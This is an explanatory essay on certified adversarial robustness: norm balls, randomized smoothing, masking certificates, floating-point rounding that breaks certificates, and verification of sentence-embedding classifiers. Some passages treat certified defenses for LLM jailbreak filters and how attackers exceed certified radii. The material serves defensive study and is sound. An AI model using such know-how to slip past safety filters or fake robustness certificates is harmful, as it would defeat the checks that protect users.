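# Why robustness guarantees for continuous inputs fail on text, programs and transaction records

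## What a robustness guarantee says and what makes an input discrete

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep its outputs correct when someone deliberately alters its inputs. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model gives a wrong or unwanted output. For example, changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see can make a classifier label a cat as a truck. Much of the mathematics of robustness was developed around image classifiers. Attackers also target spam filters, malware detectors, fraud models and chatbots, with money at stake, but the inputs to these systems are words, bytes and records, and the mathematics does not always apply to such inputs.

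### One image and the ball around it

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel. A computer stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the model usually receives it divided by 255. Suppose an attacker may change each of these scaled values by at most 8/255, which is eight steps on the original 0 to 255 scale.

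That is most of a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal here is any wrong label, and the capability is the 8/255 limit on changes. The cautious assumption about knowledge is that the attacker has the model's parameters and understands its defenses, which makes the attack white-box. Security engineers routinely assume this because a design rarely stays secret.

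All the altered images that the threat model allows for this one photograph form its perturbation set. In this case the set is a norm ball, meaning all points within a fixed distance of the original:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every } i\}, \qquad \epsilon = 8/255$$

The distance in this formula is the largest change to any single coordinate, written ℓ∞. With only two pixels, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ball for Euclidean distance (ℓ2) is a circle, and the ball for the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1) is a diamond (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*).

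A certificate is a proof that no input in the perturbation set changes the prediction. The proof is short for a very simple model, such as one that answers "cat" whenever its score, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, is above zero. If every pixel changes by at most ε, the score changes by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the score is 0.5 and that sum is 10, the worst attack within 8/255 lowers the score by about 0.31, and the answer remains "cat". The certified radius, the largest distance for which the proof works at this image, is 0.5/10 = 0.05, or nearly 13 brightness steps. An image stored as 3,072 numbers, each with up to 17 possible values within 8/255, has up to about 10^3780 versions in that range, and the proof covers all of them without checking each one.

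Deep networks are harder to certify. One method, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible value of every pixel through the network layer by layer. The result is a box that contains every output the network could produce for inputs in the ball, and usually many that it could not (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). If the correct class scores highest everywhere in the box, the image is certified. If not, the image may be vulnerable or the box may be too big. Li and colleagues call such methods incomplete. Complete methods determine whether the image is vulnerable, but the problem is NP-complete, and the known algorithms can take exponentially long. Some certificates hold with certainty, others with a stated probability such as 99.9%. Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies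 of an input and derives a probabilistic certificate from the votes.

A certificate applies to one input, not the whole model, and a prediction can be provably constant around that input but still wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

### Why adversarial training proves nothing

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimax problem. For n training examples it becomes

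$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ \max_{\delta_i \in S} \ L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, xᵢ for the i-th training input, yᵢ for its correct label, S for the set of allowed changes δᵢ, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong. In the inner part of the formula, an attacker picks the allowed change that makes the loss largest. In the outer part, the trainer picks the parameters that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data.

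An exact solution to the inner problem would certify a given image if the resulting loss were small enough. Finding one is out of reach for large networks, so a search is used instead. The search starts at a random point in the ball, works out for each pixel which direction raises the loss, takes a small step that way, moves the image back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255.

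Such a search returns a bad point, but not necessarily the worst one. Melis and colleagues write this as two inequalities: the loss that an attack finds is at most the true worst-case loss, which is at most the loss computed from a sound bound such as the interval box. Adversarial training reduces the loss that the attack finds, but the true worst-case loss can remain high. Certified training, in its original form, reduces the loss computed from the bound, which the true worst-case loss cannot exceed.

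Mądry and colleagues had decent evidence that their search missed little. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. The measured accuracy also depends on the attacker's effort. The same trained network classified 50.0% of test images correctly against seven steps of search and 45.8% against twenty. Even a perfect solution would cover only the balls around the training images, not the ball around a new photograph.

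### Three claims that share one word

People call a model "robust" on the strength of three quite different claims.

Whether a model withstands every attack tried depends on the attacks as much as on the model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published image defenses, fully broke six and partly broke a seventh. They drew the general lesson that "a defender must show no attack can succeed".

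The claim that training made attacks harder is a comparison, and it is often true and useful. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. The most robust model classifies 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. That figure is an upper bound on the share of test images the model classifies correctly throughout the ball, and further attacks can only lower it.

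A certificate supports the claim that no attack exists in a given set. The claim holds however ingenious the attacker is, even if they use methods nobody has shown yet, but its value depends on which attacks the set includes.

The distance between the last two claims is large, even on small images.

| CIFAR-10, every pixel within 8/255 | Correct, unaltered images | Correct under AutoAttack | Proved |
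|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust model in Bunzel | 93.6% | 75.28% | no figure |
| Adversarially trained network in Melis and colleagues | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Same architecture, trained for certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Highest proved figure they list (a specialised architecture) | 54.84% | no figure | 40.39% |

The "about 0%" figure comes from a small sample. A verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, so the network's true robustness could lie anywhere up to 41.99%. For the network trained for certification, this uncertainty is less than one percentage point, but the training lowered its ordinary accuracy by nearly twenty points. Computing time is also a limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes complete verification as a major bottleneck for progress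 in certifiably robust networks. Proofs are therefore scarce even for continuous inputs, which suit them best.

### A sentence, a program and a payment

Whole-number values alone do not make an input discrete in the sense that causes problems, since pixels are whole numbers too. Every storable image within 8/255 of the original lies in the continuous ball, so a proof for the ball covers it. The proof must also cover the points between stored values, which makes it harder but does no other harm. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists "the advantage of a continuous domain" as a feature of image attacks, since methods that follow gradients apply directly. Problems arise when the points between allowed values correspond to no object, and when a small numerical change can be a large real-world change.

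An attacker can alter the sentence "The drug is not approved" by misspelling a word, swapping it for another, adding or dropping words, or rephrasing the whole sentence. The model splits the text it receives into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that tokens are often pieces of words because no vocabulary of whole words is ever complete, while pieces can be combined to form new words. Each token then becomes an embedding, a vector of real numbers.

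At that point the sentence looks like an image again, and one can draw a ball around each vector. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, set the two possible perturbation sets side by side. In one, the attacker appends a fixed number of tokens to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a suffix of 20 tokens, that gives about 10^90 suffixes and no gradual path from one to the next. In the other, the attacker shifts every token's vector by a small amount. The network's arithmetic works equally well on both, but a vector halfway between "not" and "now" is generally no token, and nobody can type it. (Someone who runs the model on their own computer can feed in such a vector directly. Someone at a chat window cannot.)

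An executable file is a sequence of bytes, each from 0 to 255, the same range as a pixel value. On common Intel-type processors, the byte 116 can begin the instruction "jump if equal" and 117 the instruction "jump if not equal", so changing a byte by one step out of 255 can reverse a decision in the program. Adding thousands of bytes after the end of the file, however, often doesn't change what the program does. For malware, Carlini and colleagues observe that the alteration need not be small, as long as the program keeps its malicious behaviour and gets past the detector. Many detectors also work on numbers computed from the file (the feature space), whereas the attacker edits the file itself (the problem space).

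A card transaction contains several kinds of field. For example, a card might be used to pay $412.50 to an online electronics shop at 02:14, its fourth purchase of the day. The amount varies in steps of one cent, so it is nearly continuous. The merchant category is a code. Electronics shops are 5732 and music shops are 5733, so a small difference between codes doesn't indicate similar merchants. A thief using the card can choose another shop or wait until morning, but cannot change the age of the account. The bank calculates the number of purchases, which the thief can change only by buying again. Splitting the payment in two changes the amount, the count and the timing together.

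### Counting changes instead of measuring them

Suppose a model encodes a yes-or-no field as 0 or 1. The only possible change has size 1, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains no valid setting of that field except the original. For such features, Carlini and colleagues suggest counting the coordinates that change. This count, written ℓ0, is the Hamming distance, or the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. "The drug is not approved" and "The drug is now approved" have a Hamming distance of 1, whether we count words or characters.

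Hamming distance is undefined for "The drug is not yet approved" because that sentence is one word longer. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, is one, since a single word was inserted. The two measures can disagree even when the sequences have equal length. ABCDE and XABCD differ in all five positions, but inserting X at the front and deleting E at the end turns the first into the second, so their edit distance is only two. This difference matters a great deal for files, where adding one byte shifts every byte after it.

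Distance also depends on the unit used to count it. A single mistyped character can split one token into several, so a distance of 1 in characters may be 3 in tokens. Neither distance measures meaning. Changing one letter turned "not" into "now" and reversed the sentence, while "Regulators have yet to clear the medicine" is many edits from the original and means much the same. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) calls a valid threat model for text a great challenge for this reason, and cites a finding that 56.5% of the attacks in one earlier work changed the sentence's meaning.

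An advantage of discrete inputs is that a finite set of them can be small enough to check in full. A 20-token sentence with a vocabulary of 32,000 has 639,980 neighbours at one substitution. Running a small classifier on each is tedious but feasible, and it yields a complete proof for that set. At two substitutions, there are nearly 200 billion neighbours. Practical attackers generate a limited list of candidate paraphrases and inspect them one by one rather than search such sets exhaustively, as *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes. If every candidate fails, a paraphrase outside the list could still succeed.

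### Four ways a guarantee can fail to carry over

1. The theorem does not apply. Its proof uses an operation that the input does not allow, such as adding a little random noise to every coordinate. There is no token "bank plus 0.1". Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, regard norm-based threat models as fundamentally incompatible with discrete sequences of varying length.

2. The theorem applies and covers the wrong set. The proof about the yes-or-no field is correct and excludes the only change an attacker could make. A ball around a sentence's embedding may likewise hold many vectors that no sentence produces and miss the paraphrase that an attacker would send.

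3. The set is of the right kind and the radius is tiny. A proof against any two edits is worth little if the attacker can afford two hundred.

4. Trained robustness does not transfer. Here there was never a theorem. A model has learned to withstand altered vectors, the attacker sends altered text or altered programs, and only an experiment can show whether the one kind of practice helps against the other.

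The wrong perturbation set can also make a model look worse than it is. Carlini and colleagues defend norm balls as useful because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This argument is persuasive for images, but for text it assumes that the attacker can reach the point where the model fails, and a harmful vector in embedding space may not correspond to any sentence.

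## The Gaussian noise certificate for images, and what happens when it is applied to words

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the randomized smoothing guarantee from which many later certificates derive. Their proof depends only on how the network classifies noisy copies of an input, so it works for networks far too large for interval bounds. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defense known to work on ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photographs.

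### Voting over noisy copies

Start with any image classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when random noise is added to the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \ P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The notation on the right means adding a separate random number to each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, with each number drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.5, the typical change is half the distance from black to white. Ordinary training doesn't include such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to their training images.

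Suppose f labels 95% of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker then adds a change δ to the photograph, so g's votes now come from noisy copies of x + δ. The certificate has to guarantee that "cat" keeps more than half of the votes, whatever function f is.

### The worst classifier with the same vote

All we know about f is its vote share at x, p = 0.95, and many classifiers would produce that share. To prove the guarantee, we find the one that gives "cat" the fewest votes at x + δ and check that "cat" still has a majority.

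Take any noisy image z, and compare how likely it is to arise from the attacked photograph with how likely it is to arise from the original:

$$\frac{p(z \mid x+\delta)}{p(z \mid x)} = \exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The worst classifier answers "cat" where the ratio is lowest, because those images count for much more in the vote at x than in the vote at x + δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that no other choice is worse. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "cat" on the near side and another label beyond it.

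Only one direction now matters, and along it the noise is an ordinary bell curve. Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The boundary that leaves 95% of the copies on the "cat" side is Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645 standard deviations from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards that boundary by ‖δ‖, the Euclidean length of δ, so the vote share for "cat" at x + δ is at least

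$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the radius is 0.5 × 1.645 = 0.82. An attack of length 0.5 would leave "cat" with at least 74% of the votes.

Within a length of 0.82, the attacker can change a single colour value by 209 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by three steps each. Changing every value by eight steps, the usual ℓ∞ limit, gives a length of 1.74, which the certificate does not cover.

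The vote share alone cannot give a better bound. For any longer δ, the classifier with the flat boundary has the same share at x and changes its answer at x + δ. A real network is probably not this worst case, so its true radius may be larger, but proving this takes more information about the network.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a wrong certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for p is only 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example.

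On ImageNet, certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. The best noise level for radius 0.5 gave 49% certified accuracy and 67% ordinary accuracy, while the best level for radius 3.0 gave 12% and 44%. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that certification still requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input, and describes this as impractical for large models.

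### Where the proof needs real numbers

The first step adds ε to x, and the sum must be a valid input to f. Images meet this requirement because an image with added noise is still an array of numbers, but adding noise to a token does not produce another token. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) for this reason calls the Gaussian assumptions ill-defined for token inputs.

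The comparison of likelihoods requires the two noise distributions to overlap. Every noisy image that can arise from x + δ can also arise from x, though with a different probability, so we can use the votes at x to bound the votes at x + δ. If some noisy copies could arise only from x + δ, the votes at x would not limit how f classifies them.

The likelihood ratio also varies smoothly, so a boundary can be drawn with exactly 95% of the cloud on one side. The noise is the same in every direction, so one calculation covers all attacks of a given length.

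### Gaussian noise on token embeddings

A defender can get past the first obstacle by adding the noise to the embeddings instead. The theorem then holds. An idealised example shows what it costs. (This is an illustration, not a measurement of any model.)

Suppose every token's embedding has length 1 and the embeddings are all at right angles to one another. Replacing one token then moves the input by √2, or about 1.41. If the vote share is 0.95, the radius is 1.645σ, which reaches 1.41 only when σ is at least about 0.86.

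With that much noise, the original token usually can't be identified. If we take the dot product of the noisy vector with each of 32,000 embeddings, the original token scores 1 on average and every other token averages 0, but each score has a standard deviation of 0.86. The original's average score is therefore only about 1.2 standard deviations above zero, while the highest of 32,000 pure-noise scores is typically about 4.1 standard deviations above zero. On average, about 6,600 wrong tokens score higher than the original.

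Scaling up the embeddings doesn't help, because a swap then moves the input further and requires proportionally more noise. A better base classifier helps somewhat. If it voted unanimously on 100,000 noisy copies, σ could fall to 0.37, but about 900 wrong tokens would still rank above the right one. Protecting against two swaps with a vote share of 0.95 requires σ = 1.22, which puts the right token only 0.8 standard deviations above the average wrong one.

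Real embeddings make certification easier in some ways. They usually have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so they cannot all be at right angles, and swapping nearby tokens moves the input a shorter distance. A classifier also has to recover only the label, not every token, and a long film review may contain enough hostile words to be classified correctly under heavy noise. But the label for "The drug is not approved" may depend on the word "not".

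Images tolerate the same treatment because neighbouring pixels often carry the same information. Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution image can take more noise before its content disappears. If sixteen neighbouring pixels show the same patch of fur, averaging them cuts the noise to a quarter. Averaging cannot recover a word such as "not" in this way, because the words next to it are not copies of it.

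The ball is also a poor fit for the threat. The sentences closest to the original differ from it by one token and are 1.41 away, so a ball of any smaller radius contains no other sentence. Nearly all of the protection covers vectors that do not correspond to any text an attacker could enter.

### Hiding words instead of blurring them

Text allows another kind of noise, which replaces random tokens with a mask symbol. Many language models are trained on masked text, so f can process the result. *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where the defender masks each token independently with probability β.

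Let the attacker replace d tokens. The noise hides all d of them with probability β^d, and a masked copy of the attacked sentence is then indistinguishable from a masked copy of the original. In every other copy at least one changed token is visible, and the proof assumes the worst there: all the votes that the original won in such copies are lost. The vote share can therefore fall by at most 1 − β^d:

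$$p_{\text{adv}} \ \ge\ p - (1 - \beta^d)$$

With a share of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the certificate holds as long as β^d, the probability that all d changed tokens are hidden, is at least 0.55. If the defender masks 90% of tokens, this probability is 0.59 for five changes and 0.53 for six, so the certificate covers up to five changes. If the defender masks half of the tokens, the probability is only 0.5 for a single change, so the method certifies nothing.

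*RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to search ranking, explains intuitively why masking helps. Hiding most words rarely leaves all of the attacker's words visible, and a few of them alone are usually not enough to fool the model. The proof is more pessimistic because it assumes the attack succeeds on any masked copy that shows even one changed word.

Unlike the Gaussian radius, the bound also has a ceiling. Even with a perfect vote, the guaranteed share is only β^d, so 90% masking can never certify more than six changes at a threshold of one half. Readers can check published numbers against this ceiling. *MaskPure* (2024) lists results for RanMASK, an earlier masking method by Zeng and colleagues, on AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic.

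| Tokens masked | Changes certified, share 0.95 | Changes certified, perfect vote | Median reported for RanMASK | RanMASK accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 96.2% |
| 50% | 0 | exact tie at 1 | 1 | 95.7% |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 95.7% |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 94.5% |
| 80% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 92.0% |
| 90% | 5 | 6 | 5 | 91.1% |

At 40%, 60% and 70% masking, the reported medians are higher than the formula allows even for a perfect vote. (RanMASK masks a fixed share of the words instead of deciding separately for each word, but this makes it no likelier that all the changed words are hidden.) Chen and colleagues attribute this to an additional estimated quantity, which Zeng and colleagues used to tighten the bound without accounting for the error in estimating it. With that error included, according to Chen and colleagues, the tighter bound gives the same result as the simple one. The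 figures for 80% and 90% masking are within the formula's limit and look sound. A guarantee against five changes therefore lowers accuracy by about five points on this task, where a tenth of the words is apparently often enough to recognise the topic.

In short sentences, however, 90% masking often hides every word. For "The drug is not approved", which has five words, this happens in 59% of copies. A certificate against five changes would cover every possible five-word sentence, so the smoothed classifier would have to give all of them the same answer.

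The number of certified changes also depends heavily on the threshold. A safety filter might flag a prompt if even a tiny fraction of its masked copies look harmful. With the same share of 0.95 and 90% masking, a threshold of 0.000046 would certify 28 changes instead of five. But the certificate would then guarantee only that the detector still flags a few masked copies in 100,000. Such a filter is usable only if the detector almost never flags masked copies of harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues' detector raised no false alarms on the ordinary requests they tried, and they certified about two changed tokens on average with GPT-4o.

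Everything here concerns replacements. Proofs against insertion generally delete tokens at random instead of masking them.

### One argument, two kinds of noise

Chen and colleagues show that the Gaussian and masking proofs, though they look different, both solve what computer scientists call a fractional knapsack problem. Each possible noisy copy z is an item whose weight is its probability under the original input, p(z|x). For the worst classifier, the chosen items have a total weight of exactly p, the observed vote share, and the lowest possible total probability under the attacked input, p(z|x_adv). That second total is the vote share that survives the attack. A greedy method solves the problem by sorting the items by the ratio p(z|x_adv)/p(z|x) and taking those with the lowest ratios first until the total weight reaches p.

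With masking, copies of the original sentence fall into two groups. Copies that show at least one original token at the changed positions have total probability 1 − β^d and cannot arise from the attacked sentence. Copies that hide all of those positions are equally likely under either sentence. The worst classifier puts as much of its vote share p as it can in the first group, because those votes disappear under attack. With β = 0.9, d = 5 and p = 0.95, the first group holds 0.41, and the remaining 0.54 is the guaranteed vote share from the formula.

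For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the probability density under the attacked input to the density under the original input rises smoothly along the direction of the attack. Filling the knapsack from the lowest ratio upward produces the flat boundary, and the total probability under the attacked input is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). Chen and colleagues derive Cohen and colleagues' formula this way. For both Gaussian noise and masking, the result is the same for every attack of a given size, because it doesn't depend on the direction of the attack in the Gaussian case or on which token the attacker put in when masking is used.

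A defender could replace tokens with random other tokens instead of a mask. Every noisy copy could then arise from either the original or the attacked sentence, as with Gaussian noise, so a perfect vote at x would guarantee a perfect vote after the attack. Chen and colleagues prove that this guarantee is never worse than the one from masking for the same vote share, but that its advantage vanishes as the vocabulary grows. With 32,000 tokens, 90% replacement and one changed token, the guaranteed share at p = 0.95 rises by about 0.00003. Random replacement may also confuse the classifier more than masking does, which would lower p.

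The common form also handles inputs that are partly continuous, such as a payment with an amount and a merchant category. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to the numeric part and discrete noise to the rest, then solve a single packing problem for both. Two separate certificates would not be enough, because each could allow changes that use up the whole margin between the vote share and the threshold, and an attacker who changed both parts at once could exceed it.

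Delattre and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier for census records, which mix numeric and categorical fields. They certified over 30% of records up to a numeric radius of 1.9 when the attacker could change no categories, but none beyond 0.75 when the attacker could change two. This small result suggests that a few categorical changes could also remove most of the guarantee for transaction records.

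### Rounding makes image noise discrete too

The proofs for images assume exact real numbers. Computers round to a limited number of digits, and this is enough to invalidate certificates.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples inside certified radii, where none should exist. They moved an image towards the decision boundary by exactly the certified distance, then tried thousands of neighbouring points that differed only in the last stored digits. For linear classifiers of handwritten digits, the search succeeded on up to 23.24% of test images. One image had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, but a change of length 333.6087764918924 flipped its label.

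Most of these violations are tiny, and some come from rounding when the length of the change is measured. When Jin and colleagues required a guaranteed upper limit on that length to fall within the radius, the best success rate was 0.16%. For smoothed classifiers, they reported success rates of up to 21.11% with 100 noisy copies per vote and up to 4.79% with 10,000. Sampling error may partly explain these rates, but they left that question open.

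Rounding errors accumulate with the number of operations and the size of the values, so subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not a general fix. In one contrived linear model the error reached about 1,000. Jin and colleagues instead compute the radius with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower limit, always rounded down, and an upper limit, always rounded up, and they report the lower limit. On random linear classifiers this reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero. They left its use in other verifiers to future work.

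*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) reports a much larger gap that careful calculation of the radius would not reveal. The paper's simplest classifier takes one number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and answers 1 if the result equals the input exactly. In exact arithmetic it always answers 1. On a computer, 210/255 plus noise passed the test in all of 100,000 trials, while 0 plus noise passed 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255 using a deliberately simple, cautious bound on the vote share, and 1.9 using the standard bound. Yet the smoothed classifier gives the opposite answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

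The guarantee fails because rounding reduces the overlap that the Gaussian proof relies on. When noise is added to a pixel, the computer rounds off the last digits of the result, and the pixel's original value determines which last digits are possible. For a suitable change of at most two brightness steps, Voráček and Hein estimate that up to 99% of the noisy values of a single pixel could also have come from the altered pixel. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if half of them behave like this, the chance that a whole noisy image could have come from both originals is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million. Almost every item in the packing problem then takes up no room, so even a unanimous vote guarantees nothing against the worst classifier.

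Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use the trick to fake a certificate on a known test set. They found no substantial error in the certificates for the ordinarily trained networks they tested.

Their repair deliberately makes the noise discrete by restricting noisy pixels to whole-number brightness values, which ranged from −1,530 to 1,785 in the experiments. The program uses high-precision arithmetic to compute the exact probability of each value under a rounded bell curve, then draws values using random 64-bit integers. It never adds noise to a pixel in floating-point arithmetic, so the noisy pixel's last digits carry no trace of the original. The rounding happens before the image reaches the base classifier,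 so it counts as part of that classifier in the proof, and the Gaussian theorem applies unchanged.

With the repair, the one-number example gets the correct radius of 0.6. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the certified accuracies differed from the standard method's by at most 0.4 percentage points. The repair raised certification time from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds per image when the program reused the same random noise for every image, and to 31.70 seconds when it drew fresh noise each time.

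## Verified regions around sentence embeddings

Some encoders turn a sentence of any length into one vector, which a small classifier takes as input. Sentences of different lengths become points in the same space, so verifiers built for image classifiers can handle them. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, verified classifiers of this kind and then counted how many sentences fell inside the regions they tried to verify.

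The experiments used two collections of questions. One has 6,800 variations on "Are you a robot?" and similar-looking questions, and for half of them a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine. The other has 2,917 queries, about half of which are medical queries that a cautious chatbot should decline to answer. The classifier has to detect the questions that call for disclosure in the first collection and the medical queries in the second. An encoder with 22 million parameters produces the embeddings. The classifier receives 30 numbers per sentence and has one hidden layer of 128 units.

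The proofs cover only this small classifier, because language models are too large for current verifiers. According to Casadio and colleagues, the best verifier handles networks with tens of millions of parameters, while even BERT, a language model from 2018, has about 110 million. They propose putting a small verified classifier in front of a large model as a filter.

### Points that no sentence reaches

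A proof for a region of embedding space covers every point in it, but almost none of those points is the embedding of a sentence. There are finitely many texts of up to 1,000 characters and infinitely many points in a box of any width, so a point drawn at random from the box has probability zero of being the embedding of such a text. This mismatch between a region and the sentences it is meant to represent is called the embedding gap. Casadio and colleagues also use the term when an encoder places sentences with different meanings close together.

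Nobody can run the encoder backwards to see which sentences a proof covered. Most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence, and there is no known way to list the sentences whose embeddings fall inside a given box. We can only write a sentence, embed it and check whether each of the 30 numbers lies within the box's limits. An engineer can look at the picture when an image verifier finds a counterexample, but here the counterexample is a list of 30 numbers.

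### Small cubes and large cubes

Casadio and colleagues drew a cube (an ℓ∞ ball) around the embedding of every sensitive training sentence, trying radii of 0.005 and 0.05. They also drew one large box around the whole class, trimmed to exclude training sentences from the other class. Then they generated altered versions of the sensitive sentences, mostly by adding typos and by dropping, repeating or reordering words, and counted how many landed in a region.

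Two verifiers, ERAN and Marabou, tried to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in each region. ERAN is faster but, unlike Marabou, incomplete. Where the table gives two percentages, the first is ERAN's and the second is Marabou's; a single percentage is ERAN's. The "inside" columns count all regions, proved or not.

| Region | Robot questions inside | Robot regions proved | Medical queries inside | Medical regions proved |
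|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, radius 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Cubes, radius 0.05 | 38.47% | 0% / 1.79% | 28.49% | 5.00% / 37.96% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 47.67% | 1.80% / 11.69% | 28.74% | 50.09% / 61.57% |
| One box around the class | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% | 0% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no edited sentences. For the medical queries, only ten of 11,209 lightly edited versions of the sentences at the cubes' centres fell inside any cube. Reporting only the 97.86% verification figure would therefore make the method look more successful than it was.

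Making a 30-dimensional cube ten times wider multiplies its volume by 10^30. The larger cubes contain many more sentences, but a cube cannot be verified if any point in it is misclassified, even a point that no sentence produces. Casadio and colleagues call this the trade-off between verifiability, the share of regions proved, and generalisability, the share of altered sentences that fall inside them.

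### Perturbations that leave every token unchanged

Results for individual tokens are similar. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* that certain attention patterns inside language models stay stable when the token embeddings move a little. On BERT-tiny, a very small model, their radius of 0.001 to 0.002 was 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, so the region within that radius contains no other sentence.

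Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, perturbed the embeddings of prompts to Llama 3.2 3B with one step of adversarial search and a total budget of 0.1, then looked up the vocabulary token nearest to each perturbed vector. In all six tasks, the nearest token was the original one at every position. The shifts were small, averaging between 0.001 and 0.0075 per token.

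Small shifts can still do damage. Liu and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on the six tasks in turn against five attacks, four of which shifted embeddings by small amounts. Its average score was 37.5 under attack and 55.2 without. An attacker at a keyboard could not send most of these perturbations, since text that rounds back to the original tokens is the original text. (Developers also use such perturbations in training, for a different purpose.)

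Real paraphrases are much further away. *LAG-XAI* (2026) measured an average angle of 44 degrees between the embeddings of true paraphrases. For vectors of length 1, that is a distance of about 0.75, while the farthest corner of Casadio and colleagues' larger cube is 0.27 from its centre. The comparison is rough because the encoders differ.

### Boxes drawn around rewordings

Instead of choosing a radius, we can let sentences determine the region. Casadio and colleagues take a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and apply six word-level edits, which give versions like "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?" and "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?". They embed all seven and draw the smallest box that contains them. If x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽⁷⁾ are the embeddings, the box is

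$$H = \{\,z : \min_i x^{(i)}_j \le z_j \le \max_i x^{(i)}_j \ \text{for every coordinate } j\,\}$$

The box can be wide in the directions that harmless edits move the embedding and narrow in the others, whereas a cube has the same width in every direction.

Even so, the box includes a lot of unneeded space. It has 2^30 corners, over a billion, and each combines extreme values that may come from different rewordings. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all seven points, would fit more closely, but computing it takes on the order of 7^15 steps, nearly five trillion, for each sentence.

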